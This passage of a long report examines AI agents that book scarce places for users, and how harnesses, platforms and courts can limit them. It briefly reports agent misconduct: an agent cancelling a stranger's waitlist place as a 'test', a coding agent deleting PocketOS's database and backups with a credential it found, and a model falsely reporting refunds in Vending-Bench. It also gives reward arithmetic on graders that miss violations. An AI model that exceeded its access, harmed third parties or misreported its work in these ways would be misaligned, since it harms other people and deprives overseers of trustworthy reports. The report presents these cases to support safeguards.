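Training favours waiting only if the grader notices more than 93% of removals. If the grader instead gives −1 for each removal it notices, the second score becomes 0.3 × (1 − *p*) − *p*, and training favours waiting once the grader notices about 22%. A developer who can't catch every violation should therefore heavily penalise the ones it catches.

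A grader that only compares databases won't detect an agent that checks for places every half second, because checking changes no record. The grader would have to count requests as well. It must also allow some losses to other people, because an agent can legitimately take the last free place and leave somebody without one.

A model that behaves well in training may not do so when making real bookings, for instance if it mistakes a live site for a simulation. OpenAI tries to prevent this by telling its models to act "as if side effects will manifest in reality", even when they are probably in a test.

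### Permissions and the PocketOS deletion

Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever it has learned to prefer. The harness or the account provider checks each action before it happens and blocks any that the agent is not permitted to take.

In April 2026, a coding agent without such limits deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, had misinterpreted a routine task. The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS lost reservations and customer records. The agent reportedly used a credential it had found, although the OECD's AI-generated summary doesn't mention this.

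Narrow permissions could have prevented the deletion at several points. The harness could have let the agent use only the credentials assigned to its task. The credential could have lacked permission to delete a database. Even if both limits had failed, requiring a different credential to delete the backups would have saved them. Human monitoring would have been little help, because nobody can read a warning, understand it and stop an agent within nine seconds.

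The gym case is harder because the agent needed only its user's ordinary login. Bird could have let it create bookings but not cancel them, though that would make it less useful when plans change. A better limit would let it cancel only his own bookings.

OpenAI suggests recording an agent's scope in a structured form that software can check. The example below uses OpenAI's field names with values invented for a gym errand.

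| Field | Possible value |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Read the timetable, create a booking, cancel a booking |
| latest_time | Friday, 6 p.m. |
| max_cost | $0 |
| tool_constraints | The user's own records only, at most seven days ahead, one check a minute |
| additional_details | Morning classes preferred |

A harness could enforce the limit on records by loading the user's bookings from her account page and keeping a list of their numbers. In the earlier example, Bird's list would contain only record 704, so the harness would block the agent's request to cancel record 701. The harness would then perform the ownership check that the gym's server lacked.

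To enforce permissions, the harness has to identify what each request to a site does. An agent with a terminal might send a cancellation in a form the harness doesn't recognise. Blocking every unfamiliar request would be safer, but the agent would then fail on any site its developer hadn't studied. Permissions are therefore easiest to enforce through an official connection with a short list of known operations, and hardest in a general-purpose browser.

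### Limits on requests and open bookings

The harness is also a good place to limit how often an agent checks for openings. If the limit is only an instruction to the model, a script the model writes may exceed it. A program like Muse's Sentinel, which must approve everything the agent sends to the internet, could count the requests.

An agent limited to one check a minute would have no better chance of getting a cancelled place than a person who checks that often. The user would still benefit, because the agent could keep checking while she worked or slept.

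A harness can also limit its user to one reservation per meal, which would keep the agent from booking tables at four restaurants for the same Saturday evening. It can stop the agent from renewing a hold that expired because the user didn't answer.

Each agreed scope must also include what OpenAI calls a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. In OpenAI's example, an agent booking a business trip to London has a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to finish. Without a timer, the agent that sought a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib would send Resy 144,000 requests in a month at its reported rate.

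These limits apply to each agent separately, so they don't stop many agents from crowding out people who book by hand. If 40 diners each have an agent that checks for a table once a minute, and 20 people check by hand at the same rate, all 60 have an equal chance. The 20 people together get the table only a third of the time, even though every agent keeps to its limit.

If one developer ran all 40 agents, it could check once a minute for all 40 diners and choose one of them at random when it found a table. The restaurant would get far fewer requests, and people checking by hand would nearly regain their old odds. But each of the developer's customers would have a 0.12% chance of getting the table, down from 1.7%, so a developer has little commercial reason to do this.

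### Why the user's approval is not enough

Current products usually ask the user before spending money. A reporter for the travel magazine Afar asked two agents to find a flight from Washington to Cancún. Google's Gemini agent stopped once to get the traveller's details and again to ask permission to buy. Muse asked whether the reporter was ready to book, then requested passport and contact details. Delta and Southwest let approved agents help find flights, but travellers have to sign in and finish the purchase with the airline themselves.

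These checks protect the user's money, but they might not have protected the gym member. Giving up a place on a waitlist usually involves no payment, so a confirmation shown only at checkout would never have appeared.

A prompt can also omit what the user needs to know. Afar's reporter could have approved Gemini's $767 fare without knowing about a fare $138 lower, which another Google tool found within ten seconds. A gym member who sees "Cancel reservation 701?" may assume that the reservation is her own. The prompt should show whose reservation she would be cancelling and what that person would lose.

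But even a fully informed user can't consent on someone else's behalf. She can decide to spend her own money or give up her own place. Anthropic similarly tells Claude to respect a user's decisions about matters "within their own life and purview". Alice's place on the waitlist is outside Bird's purview, so his approval would only have made him more responsible for taking it. The gym's staff may have the authority to reorder the list, and an agent could draft a message asking them to.

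People may also approve prompts out of habit. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". It offers this as a reason for designing agents to ask less often, but gives no measurements of how often users approve prompts without reading them.

Asking the user for approval less often could make her more likely to notice a harmful action. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a month and one of them would harm a stranger. If it asks about all 500 and the user properly reads one prompt in 20, she has a 5% chance of noticing the harmful one. If it asks about only the ten riskiest actions and she properly reads half of those prompts, her chance rises to 50%. This works only if the agent ranks the harmful action among the ten riskiest. The agent in Bird's account called its cancellation a test, so it might not have ranked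 it that high.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access or decision-making authority. It also recommends that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly those that may involve third-party services or other users.

This advice rightly emphasizes other users, but the person reviewing the agent's actions will usually be the one who benefits from them. It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks are low-risk. Most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk. Restricting the agent's access is more dependable because it works even when the user fails to foresee what could go wrong.

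### Logs and reports

A log can show what happened and help someone repair the damage, though it doesn't prevent anything by itself. OpenAI tells its models to document their actions and explain how to reverse them. The harness should also keep its own record, because a model's account of its conduct can be false, as with the unpaid refunds in Vending-Bench. In the gym case, such a record would be better evidence than Bird's image of the chat.

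Third parties can't normally see such a log. The removed gym member would need to know that an agent was involved before she could ask for the log, and the user might refuse to share it. A log that includes every page the agent visits may also contain private messages or payment details, which is a good reason not to make it widely available.

An agent that finds a flaw should stop before testing it on anyone else's record, and should tell its user what it found. It also needs to treat the task as blocked, because reporting one flaw and then looking for another isn't stopping. OpenAI requires an agent that can't finish within its scope to tell the user and ask for approval to go further.

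It is less clear who else should hear about the flaw. OpenAI doesn't want its models to become whistleblowers or enforce the law on their own initiative, so under its rules the agent wouldn't contact the gym without instructions. This keeps the agent from making mistaken accusations or sharing private information. But a user who benefits from the flaw may not want it fixed. Bird had his agent draft a report to the software supplier, but a less conscientious member could have kept quiet.

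### A decision procedure

The limits discussed so far can be combined into four questions for an agent to answer before each action. This procedure is an illustration, and no developer is known to use it.

1. Whose record changes?
2. Does a posted rule allow the action, whatever the server accepts?
3. Can the agent undo it and leave everyone where they were?
4. Is the user entitled to approve it?

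The agent refuses and reports the problem if a posted rule forbids the action or the user isn't entitled to approve it. If the action is allowed, affects only the user's records, can be undone and falls within what the user requested, the agent acts without asking. In all other cases it asks first, including when it can't tell whether one of these conditions is met.

The table applies the procedure to the gym case, assuming that the gym doesn't ban agents altogether.

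| Action | Whose record changes? | Does a posted rule allow it? | Can it be undone? | Can Bird approve it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the timetable | Nobody's | Yes | Nothing to undo | Yes | Act |
| Book a class within the limit | Bird's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Act |
| Book a class weeks ahead | Bird's | No | Yes | No, the limit is the gym's | Refuse and report |
| Explain how the waitlist works | Nobody's | Yes | Nothing to undo | Yes | Act |
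| Cancel the first member's place as a test | Hers | No | No | No | Refuse and report |
| Email the supplier about the flaw | Nobody's | Yes | No | Yes | Ask |

The early booking fails because the gym set the limit and Bird can't waive it, even though the agent could cancel the booking later. The test cancellation fails three of the questions. According to Bird, the agent didn't learn that it couldn't restore the other member's place until it tried. An agent should therefore assume that it can't undo an action unless it already knows how.

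When Bird asked about moving up the waitlist, the agent could have told him that the server might accept cancellations of other members' places, said that it had not tested this, and offered to write to the supplier. That would have answered his question without the member at the top of the list losing her place.

The procedure depends on the agent answering accurately. An agent that mistakes a real person's record for dummy data gets the first question wrong, so it is safer for the harness to check ownership. The second question requires the agent to consider what a rule is for. An agent that reads rules as narrowly as Claude Opus 4.5 read the airline's ban on changes could approve almost anything.

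The procedure can also be too strict. If a restaurant bans all outside software, the agent has to refuse to fill in a form for a blind diner, even though helping would take no unfair advantage of anyone. A developer could make an exception for accessibility, but its agent would then be deciding which of the restaurant's rules to obey. Asking the restaurant for permission is better if the restaurant responds.

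The procedure is also too lenient in one respect, because it considers each action separately. An agent that checks for a table every half second doesn't change anyone's record, and each check could pass all four questions. The procedure therefore has to be combined with limits on requests and open bookings.

### What careful agents give up

An agent that asks about everything isn't very useful. Afar's reporter found that using the Gemini agent was slower and harder than booking by hand, partly because it kept stopping for information or permission. Anthropic counts unnecessary check-ins as a fault and says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling their effects on the world.

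The procedure would rarely interfere with ordinary errands. An agent can order a meal without altering a stranger's record, and it seldom needs to check availability every second. Having to confirm purchases may not put off many customers either. In a survey by the travel research company Skift, cited by Afar, only 2% of leisure travellers were willing to let an agent book a ticket on its own.

When places are scarce, the user of a careful agent can lose to someone with a less careful one. How much the user gives up depends on the limit. A ban on cancelling strangers' places takes little away, because few servers are likely to allow it and none should. Users give up much more if their agent is limited to one check a minute, since a rival that checks every second would nearly always get the place first.

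Less careful agents don't always do better, as the blocked Resy account and GPT-5.6 Sol's win in the Vending-Bench Arena show. But these are isolated results, so a developer can't assume that the benefits of restraint will offset its drawbacks.

The objection is therefore largely right about limits on speed. Like Maya and Tom, each developer has a reason to let its agents check a little faster than its rivals'. People who run a harness such as OpenClaw on their own computers can also remove any limit it contains. A developer can stop its own agents from cancelling strangers' bookings whatever its competitors do, but a limit on speed will put its users at a disadvantage unless other agents have to follow it too.

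## What platforms can change

A platform can apply the same rules to every agent, because every booking request has to reach its server. People who use careful agents then don't lose out to people whose agents are less careful. The platform can also change how it allocates places so that speed gives no one an advantage. Platforms find it much harder to tell who or what is sending a request.

### Checks on the server

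If Bird's account is right, the gym's software supplier could have prevented both problems without knowing that an agent was involved. The server needed to reject dates beyond the gym's limit and cancellations from anyone but the record's owner.

The same software may have other posted rules that nobody enforces. To find them, the supplier can list everything the booking page hides, greys out or limits, then send each forbidden request directly to a test copy of the server. Every request that succeeds reveals a missing check.

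Some unwanted cancellations will still get through, because staff click on the wrong name and agents misunderstand their users. The server can make these recoverable by marking a record as cancelled instead of deleting it, and by keeping the time the member joined the waitlist. Staff could then restore her exact place. The server should also email a member whenever she loses a place, since she is most likely to spot a mistake.

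A place in the class is harder to restore. If someone wrongly cancels Alice's booking at 10:00 and Ben takes the place at 10:01, the gym can't return it to Alice without taking it from Ben. If the gym waited ten minutes before offering the place to Ben, Alice would have time to object. The gym would have to skip the delay shortly before a class, or the place might go unused.

| Measure | Booking past the gym's limit | Cancelling another member's place |
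|---|---|---|
| Date check | Stops it | No effect |
| Ownership check | No effect | Stops it |
| Recoverable cancellation | No effect | Lets staff reverse it |
| Rate limit | No effect | No effect, since one request is enough |

### Limits on checks and holds

Rate limits help against crowding. In the earlier race for one cancelled place, allowing each account only one check a minute would give the agent the same 4.8% chance as each of the 20 people. But an agent with 20 accounts can rotate through them to check every three seconds, which gives it a 63% chance. The platform could also count requests by internet address, but this would slow down people in an office or university who share a connection.

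A waitlist that offers open places in order avoids this problem, but it doesn't help when a venue first releases its places, because people then race to book or to join the list.

Platforms can limit holds too. Five agents that keep renewing ten-minute holds can keep five places off sale. If each account had to wait 50 minutes after letting a hold expire, those agents would block less than one place on average (5 × 10/60 ≈ 0.83). The rule would also delay a customer whose hold ran out while she looked for her bank card, so a platform might allow one retry.

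### What a signed request shows

Websites usually recognise bots by the name a program gives or the internet address it uses. Any program can give a false name, and many customers of a cloud company may use the same addresses. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, lets an agent identify itself with a cryptographic signature instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the process:

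1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign part of each request. The signed part includes at least the site's domain name, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
3. The site's server fetches the public key from that address or uses a saved copy.
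4. The server checks the signature against the request. If they match, somebody with the private key made the signature.

The site can then block, allow or slow down requests linked to that address. A valid signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it is allowed to do what it requests. An operator with a bad reputation can also switch to a new address.

The minimum signature is too weak for cancelling a booking. It covers the site but not the action, so anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A booking platform would do better to require signatures to cover the whole request, including the number of the booking to be cancelled.

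If Meta signed every Muse request under one address, a rate limit of one check a minute per address would make millions of users share that check. The platform would also have to set limits for each customer's account. Giving every user a personal key would solve this, but Meunier and Major warn that sites could use such keys to track people.

Web Bot Auth is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft charter from the task force set a target of April 2026 for the specifications, but the current draft dates from September 2026 and expires in March 2027.

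Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature but adds Visa's approval. According to Visa, an approved agent sends a merchant a signed request that includes the agent's intent to look at or buy a product, whether the customer already has an account with the merchant, and, optionally, payment data.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, then uses the agent's public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed part. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the merchant or its web infrastructure provider also checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. Each signature works only once and for a limited time, so a copied one is useless.

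By late November 2026, Visa was offering merchants instructions and sample code. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard is building Web Bot Auth into its own system for agent purchases and that American Express also plans to use it.

Visa's registry gives merchants more assurance than a key that anyone can publish, but it also gives Visa power over which agents can shop. The IETF's draft charter warned against new "choke points" of this kind. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home could publish a key under Web Bot Auth but might struggle to get Visa's approval.

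### What a mandate proves

Merchants and banks also need to know whether the user agreed to a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to provide evidence of this through mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits.

In the version Google announced, if the user is present, the merchant fixes the items and the price, and she approves them on her device, which signs a cart mandate. If she wants the agent to buy something later in her absence, she signs an intent mandate, which might authorise two concert tickets for up to $200 before Friday. The agent can then buy them within those limits without asking her again. The card network and the bank learn from a separate payment mandate that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

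The companies handling the sale can verify the signatures and compare the purchase with the limits. If the user later denies buying the tickets, the mandate is good evidence that she, or at least someone with access to her device, authorised the purchase.

A mandate doesn't show that the agent treated other customers fairly. The agent could check for tickets every 0.4 seconds, put four pairs on hold and buy one pair for $180. The purchase would satisfy the mandate, and the record wouldn't show the three pairs that nobody else could buy in the meantime. In the gym case there might have been no mandate, since no payment was involved.

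A signature wouldn't have saved the gym member's place either, because a server without an ownership check accepts signed and unsigned cancellations alike. But it could have given the supplier a record that an agent sent the request, which would help confirm or refute Bird's account.

Signatures would be more useful to Resy, which blocked an investor's account because his agent sent so many requests. If the agent had signed its requests, Resy could have slowed the agent down and still let the investor book his family dinner himself. But agents have little reason to sign if doing so only makes them easier to block. Platforms that want agents to identify themselves have to offer something in return, such as a reliable way to book.

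### Retailers that work with Muse

Several British companies have offered Meta that kind of access. When Muse launched in the United Kingdom on 24 November 2026, Meta had agreements with Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's and easyJet, among others. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) describes two arrangements. Some companies let a customer connect her account so that Muse can reorder her usual shopping or find a booking, while others help Muse navigate their websites.

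Mark Given, Sainsbury's chief technology, marketing and data officer, said the supermarket agreed because agents could help with routine work such as checking offers and filling a basket, according to etailment's *Meta Muse* (2026). Customers choose how much access Muse gets and have the final say on every order. Sainsbury's called the launch a cautious start and plans to take account of customer feedback.

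Meta's AI agent Muse uses a merchant's ordinary website when there is no connector, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*, so merchants can't keep it away by refusing to cooperate. With a connector, a merchant can tell which requests come from Muse, limit what they do and switch off a single function if it causes trouble.

Grocery delivery slots can be scarce, especially before Christmas. David Singleton, a Meta engineering executive, said that Muse can choose a slot and place the order at Ocado and Sainsbury's (The News International, *Mark Zuckerberg brings AI-powered shopping to UK with Muse*, 2026). If the partnership lets Muse check for slots more often than a person can, it gives Muse users an advantage over other shoppers. In its announcement, Meta promises that users will stay in control but doesn't mention any limit on how often Muse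 checks.

A restaurant with 12 seats is unlikely to negotiate directly with Meta, so it depends on the terms its booking platform accepts. OpenTable is one of Muse's launch partners in Britain.

### United's ban

United Airlines took the opposite approach on 11 November 2026, when it banned outside AI agents from booking flights for travellers. Agents now need written permission to use its website or app. United's contract with passengers also bars agents from making or changing bookings, even under the traveller's supervision, and the ban extends to travel agencies and booking aggregators. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that United says it will cancel such bookings without notice, except those made before the announcement.

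United gave two main reasons. Sharing a password with an agent could expose private information or lead to unwanted purchases, account changes or lost frequent-flyer miles. The airline also said that agents could break federal rules, because a person has to confirm at check-in that her luggage contains no prohibited items.

The security concern is reasonable but doesn't require a complete ban. Southwest, for example, has customers finish their purchases on its own website, so they don't have to give an agent their airline password. The luggage rule is a good reason to keep agents out of check-in, but not out of booking.

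United also has commercial reasons for restricting AI agents. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't "want to create another middleman", according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money and that United undoubtedly wants to avoid paying for a surge of bot searches. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines worried that AI companies might eventually demand payment for bookings, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*.

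None of these reasons concerns travellers who lose seats to agents, although Afar mentions that automated searches can tie up seats. Other companies disagree about whether to allow agents. Amazon has blocked Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*.

Travellers can still plan trips with AI and book United flights themselves. The ban exempts accessibility tools, but a blind traveller who uses a general agent such as Muse to fill in forms may not know whether the exemption covers her.

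United's cancellations could also affect people who never used an agent. The airline has detected relatively few agent bookings, and rare events are hard to detect without false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that agents make 100 of every 100,000 bookings, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of agents' bookings and 99% of people's. It would flag 99 of the agents' bookings, but also 999 of the 99,900 that people made, so people would have made about 91% of the flagged bookings. An airline should therefore contact a traveller before cancelling her ticket.

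### Going back to the telephone

Jeremy King, one of the London restaurateurs who prefer phone bookings, said he liked new technology but restaurants would have to manage without it if it worked against them, according to Infostart. Dave Strauss of Bouchon Racine gets emails offering AI to handle his bookings and calls, and said they make him even less inclined to use it.

Phone booking is unfair to some customers too. A nurse whose shift keeps her from booking online at noon can't phone at 11 a.m. either, and a deaf customer may not be able to call at all. The restaurant also has to pay someone to answer. If 60 people call for three minutes each, answering them takes three hours, including the time spent on people who don't get a table.

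### A lottery instead of a race

A batch lottery doesn't reward speed the way phone lines and websites do when they serve whoever gets through first. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2021) compares the two systems using a mathematical model and a laboratory experiment.

They began after the German Foreign Office contacted them about visa appointments. The appointments were free, but scalpers used software to take them as soon as they appeared and sold them to applicants. Some people paid up to $500 for an appointment at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran or Shanghai.

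Consulates check names, but scalpers found a way around this. A scalper would book an appointment under a fake name, find a buyer, then cancel the booking and rebook the same appointment in the buyer's name before anyone else could take it.

The Foreign Office offered more appointments and waited before re-releasing cancelled ones, but scalpers stayed active. Keeping the release time secret wouldn't help either, since software that watches the page all day will still notice new appointments first.

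The batch system holds a draw at the end of each set period, such as a day, and puts cancelled appointments into the next draw. A scalper can't move an appointment from a fake name to a buyer's, because anyone in the next draw might win it.

Scalping should no longer pay, because a scalper cannot improve an applicant's chances. If there are *m* appointments and *N* applications, and *N* is larger than *m*, each application wins with probability *m*/*N*, whoever submits it. With 20 appointments and 30 applications, an applicant has a 67% chance whether she applies herself or pays a scalper to do it, so she has no reason to pay.

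Fake applications don't make the scalper's service more valuable. If she adds 970 of them, every genuine application, including those she submits for customers, has a 2% chance of winning an appointment. On average, fake names win 19.4 of the 20 appointments, but she can't sell those. The lottery makes flooding the system unprofitable, though someone who only wanted to cause disruption could still do it.

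In the 2019 version of their paper, Hakimov and colleagues show that, under reasonable assumptions, the batch system has an equilibrium in which scalpers stay out. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The online appendix describes another equilibrium, so theory alone doesn't guarantee a single outcome.

They therefore tested both systems in a laboratory, where participants played scalpers and appointment seekers under low and high demand. Scalpers kept entering the market at a profit only under the first-come, first-served system with high demand. By the last round of the batch system, fewer than 20% of scalpers entered at either level of demand, and they made no profit. Appointment seekers were also better off under the batch system.

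Participants departed from the theory in one way, often refusing to buy from a scalper even when the price was worth paying and they had no other way to get an appointment. The researchers think participants were trying to discourage high prices. Applicants who urgently need a visa might be less willing to refuse, so scalping under first-come, first-served booking could be more profitable in real life than in the experiment.

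The study didn't test personal agents, but the lottery takes away their speed advantage too. An agent that applies in its user's real name gets one entry, the same as a person who fills in the form herself. The server also handles just one application from each person instead of repeated checks.

When someone cancels a place in a class that starts in two hours, a daily draw would be too late, but the platform could collect requests for ten minutes and then draw a winner. Anyone who checks the page once a minute would have time to enter, so an agent that checks every second would have no advantage over them. Someone who checks once an hour would have only a one in six chance of seeing the place in time, so an agent could still help them.

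### One person, one entry

Extra accounts improve a person's chances in a lottery, even though speed may not. If 20 people each enter once for a single place and another person enters with 20 accounts, she has a 50% chance of winning and each of the others has a 2.5% chance. If she had also entered only once, everyone would have had a 4.8% chance. A platform that runs a lottery therefore has to tie each entry to a real person.

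A batch system is harder for restaurants to run than for consulates, because restaurants rarely check names at the door. Hakimov and colleagues warn that without identity checks, a scalper can flood the system with fake applications, win nearly every slot and sell them all. To prevent this, a restaurant would have to draw names, forbid winners from transferring their tables and check that the winner is among the guests.

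Many booking sites don't seem ready for these agents. DataDome's *Security Alert* reports that bots could create fake accounts on every table-booking site the company tested, and that only 40% sent a confirmation email or one-time code when someone registered or logged in. DataDome, which sells bot protection, doesn't say how many sites it tested, but there may have been only five, since all its percentages are multiples of 20.

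Stronger checks also exclude honest people. Limiting each bank card to one entry shuts out people without cards. Official documents are harder to fake, but the booking company then has to store sensitive data just to take a dinner reservation. In public services, the people excluded may be those who most need an appointment. IPP's *Allocation of online appointments* (2021), a French policy brief, lists migrants' requests for legal status among the services that require an appointment. If the booking system accepted only French identity papers, many of these migrants couldn't apply.

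Lotteries disadvantage other people too. A diner willing to wait or refresh a page for hours has no better chance than someone who barely wants the table. People who have to arrange childcare or travel can't do so until the draw. A lottery for medical appointments that ignores urgency could put someone with a minor complaint ahead of someone who is seriously ill.

Agents could also make lotteries more crowded, because entering takes little effort. Suppose a diner's agent enters draws at four restaurants for the same evening, with a 20% chance in each. She has a 59% chance of getting at least one table (1 − 0.8⁴), but wins 0.8 tables on average. She can use only one, so about 0.21 tables per diner would go to people who have already won one. A platform running all four draws could remove each winner from the rest. Restaurants on different platforms would need another way to discourage extra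 entries.

### The price of a spare booking

A deposit gives customers a reason not to book places they probably won't use. Let *q* be the chance that a customer uses a booking, *v* its value to her if she does, and *d* a deposit that she gets back only if she turns up. She gains *v* with probability *q* and loses *d* with probability 1 − *q*, so the booking is worth making if

*qv* > (1 − *q*)*d*

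Suppose she has a 20% chance of using a spare booking, which would be worth $50 to her if she used it. Her expected gain is $10, and her expected loss from forfeiting a deposit of d dollars is 0.8*d. The two are equal when the deposit is $12.50, so with any larger deposit her expected loss exceeds her expected gain.

The table compares customers who all value a booking at $50 but differ in how likely they are to use it.

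| Chance of using the booking | Deposit above which it isn't worth making | Average loss with a $20 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12.50 | $16 |
| 50% | $50 | $10 |
| 80% | $200 | $4 |
| 95% | $950 | $1 |

A $20 deposit deters the first customer and costs the last one very little. It would also deter a diner from booking four restaurants if she was equally likely to go to each. She would have a 25% chance of using each booking, so if a table was worth $50 to her, a deposit above $16.67 would make booking it not worthwhile. Even a smaller deposit might deter her, since a spare table is worth less to someone who already has a good one.

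The calculation assumes that customers lose the deposit if they cancel. Many restaurants return it to anyone who cancels a day ahead, which makes spare bookings free until then. People sometimes forget the deadline, but an agent can cancel three spare tables a minute before it. The restaurant then has a day to fill the tables, but other diners may already have made different plans.

Deposits are less effective against resellers. If a reseller has a 50% chance of selling a table for $200, only a deposit of more than $200 makes the booking unprofitable. Restaurants also have to collect the deposit when the customer books, in case the card is invalid.

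Wealthy diners can keep making spare bookings too. Someone who values the table at $200 and has a 20% chance of using it will accept any deposit below $50. The same deposit could discourage a poorer customer who intends to come but can't afford to pay in advance.

People with unpredictable lives also lose more to deposits. A nurse whose shifts change at short notice may make each booking in good faith and still miss one in five. With a $20 deposit, she loses $4 per booking on average, compared with $1 for someone who misses one in 20.

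A restaurant could help her by returning the deposit whenever another customer takes the table. But at a popular restaurant this would weaken the deterrent. If the restaurant refills 90% of cancelled tables, a $20 deposit costs someone who cancels only $2 on average, and the restaurant would have to charge a deposit of more than $125 to deter the spare booking in the first example. Refunding only customers who give a good reason would let the restaurant keep the deposit low, but staff would have to judge the excuses, and an agent can write a convincing one in seconds.

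## The law on shutting agents out and on answering for harm

A platform that can't reliably detect an agent may ask a court to keep it out. The leading American case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI start-up whose browser can shop on Amazon for its users. The courts have had to decide whether an anti-hacking law lets a retailer exclude an agent that its customer chose.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

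Perplexity released the Comet browser in 2025. It runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant can also work inside the user's signed-in account and place orders.

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to identify the agent in the text a browser sends to describe itself. Doing so would have let Amazon block the agent. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising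 Comet as Google's Chrome browser.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the part of the CFAA that Amazon used, it had to show that Perplexity:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had,
3. obtained information by doing so,
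4. obtained it from a protected computer, a category that includes computers used in interstate commerce, and
5. caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The parties mainly disputed the first requirement. Perplexity argued that the user's browser, rather than Perplexity's own computers, contacted Amazon's computers, much as Apple's Safari does when it fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant moves around the store by itself on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that had its users' consent to send messages through Facebook but continued after Facebook told it to stop.

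On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. She found that Perplexity probably had the customers' permission to enter their accounts but lacked Amazon's. Amazon easily met the $5,000 threshold because its staff had spent many hours building tools to block Comet. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put it on hold.

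On 4 August, three appeals judges cancelled the injunction. Smith (2026), writing for them in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the Assistant is her tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. Perplexity receives screenshots and returns instructions, but on the evidence before the court it doesn't enter Amazon's servers.

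Smith also relied on the rule that courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and if Perplexity were breaking it, customers who used the Assistant could face prosecution for helping. The judges doubted that Congress had intended this.

The precedents didn't settle whether the user or the company behind the agent accesses the platform's computers. In the Power Ventures case, the court assumed without discussion that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. At the hearing in June, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to go in. But he joined a decision that treated Perplexity more like the maker of a tool.

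### What the ruling leaves open

In its August ruling, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far. It did not give agents a right to enter platforms. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds. A platform can therefore still block an agent by technical means or close the account of a customer who breaks its terms.

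Lawyers have cautiously drawn wider conclusions from the decision. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says it may give AI developers some protection. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) call it an early and influential guide for retailers choosing a legal response to outside agents. These are predictions about later cases, where a small technical difference could change the result.

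Muse and ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, contact a shop from computers that Meta and OpenAI provide, so these companies can't use Perplexity's main argument. They could still argue that the user is the one who enters, because the user directs the visit. OpenClaw is closer to Comet because people run it on their own computers. The court expressly left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself enters.

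Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

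Perplexity asked Judge Chesney to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the complaint but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue, though Amazon still has to prove them (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

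| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | District court | Temporary ban on the Assistant in customers' Amazon accounts |
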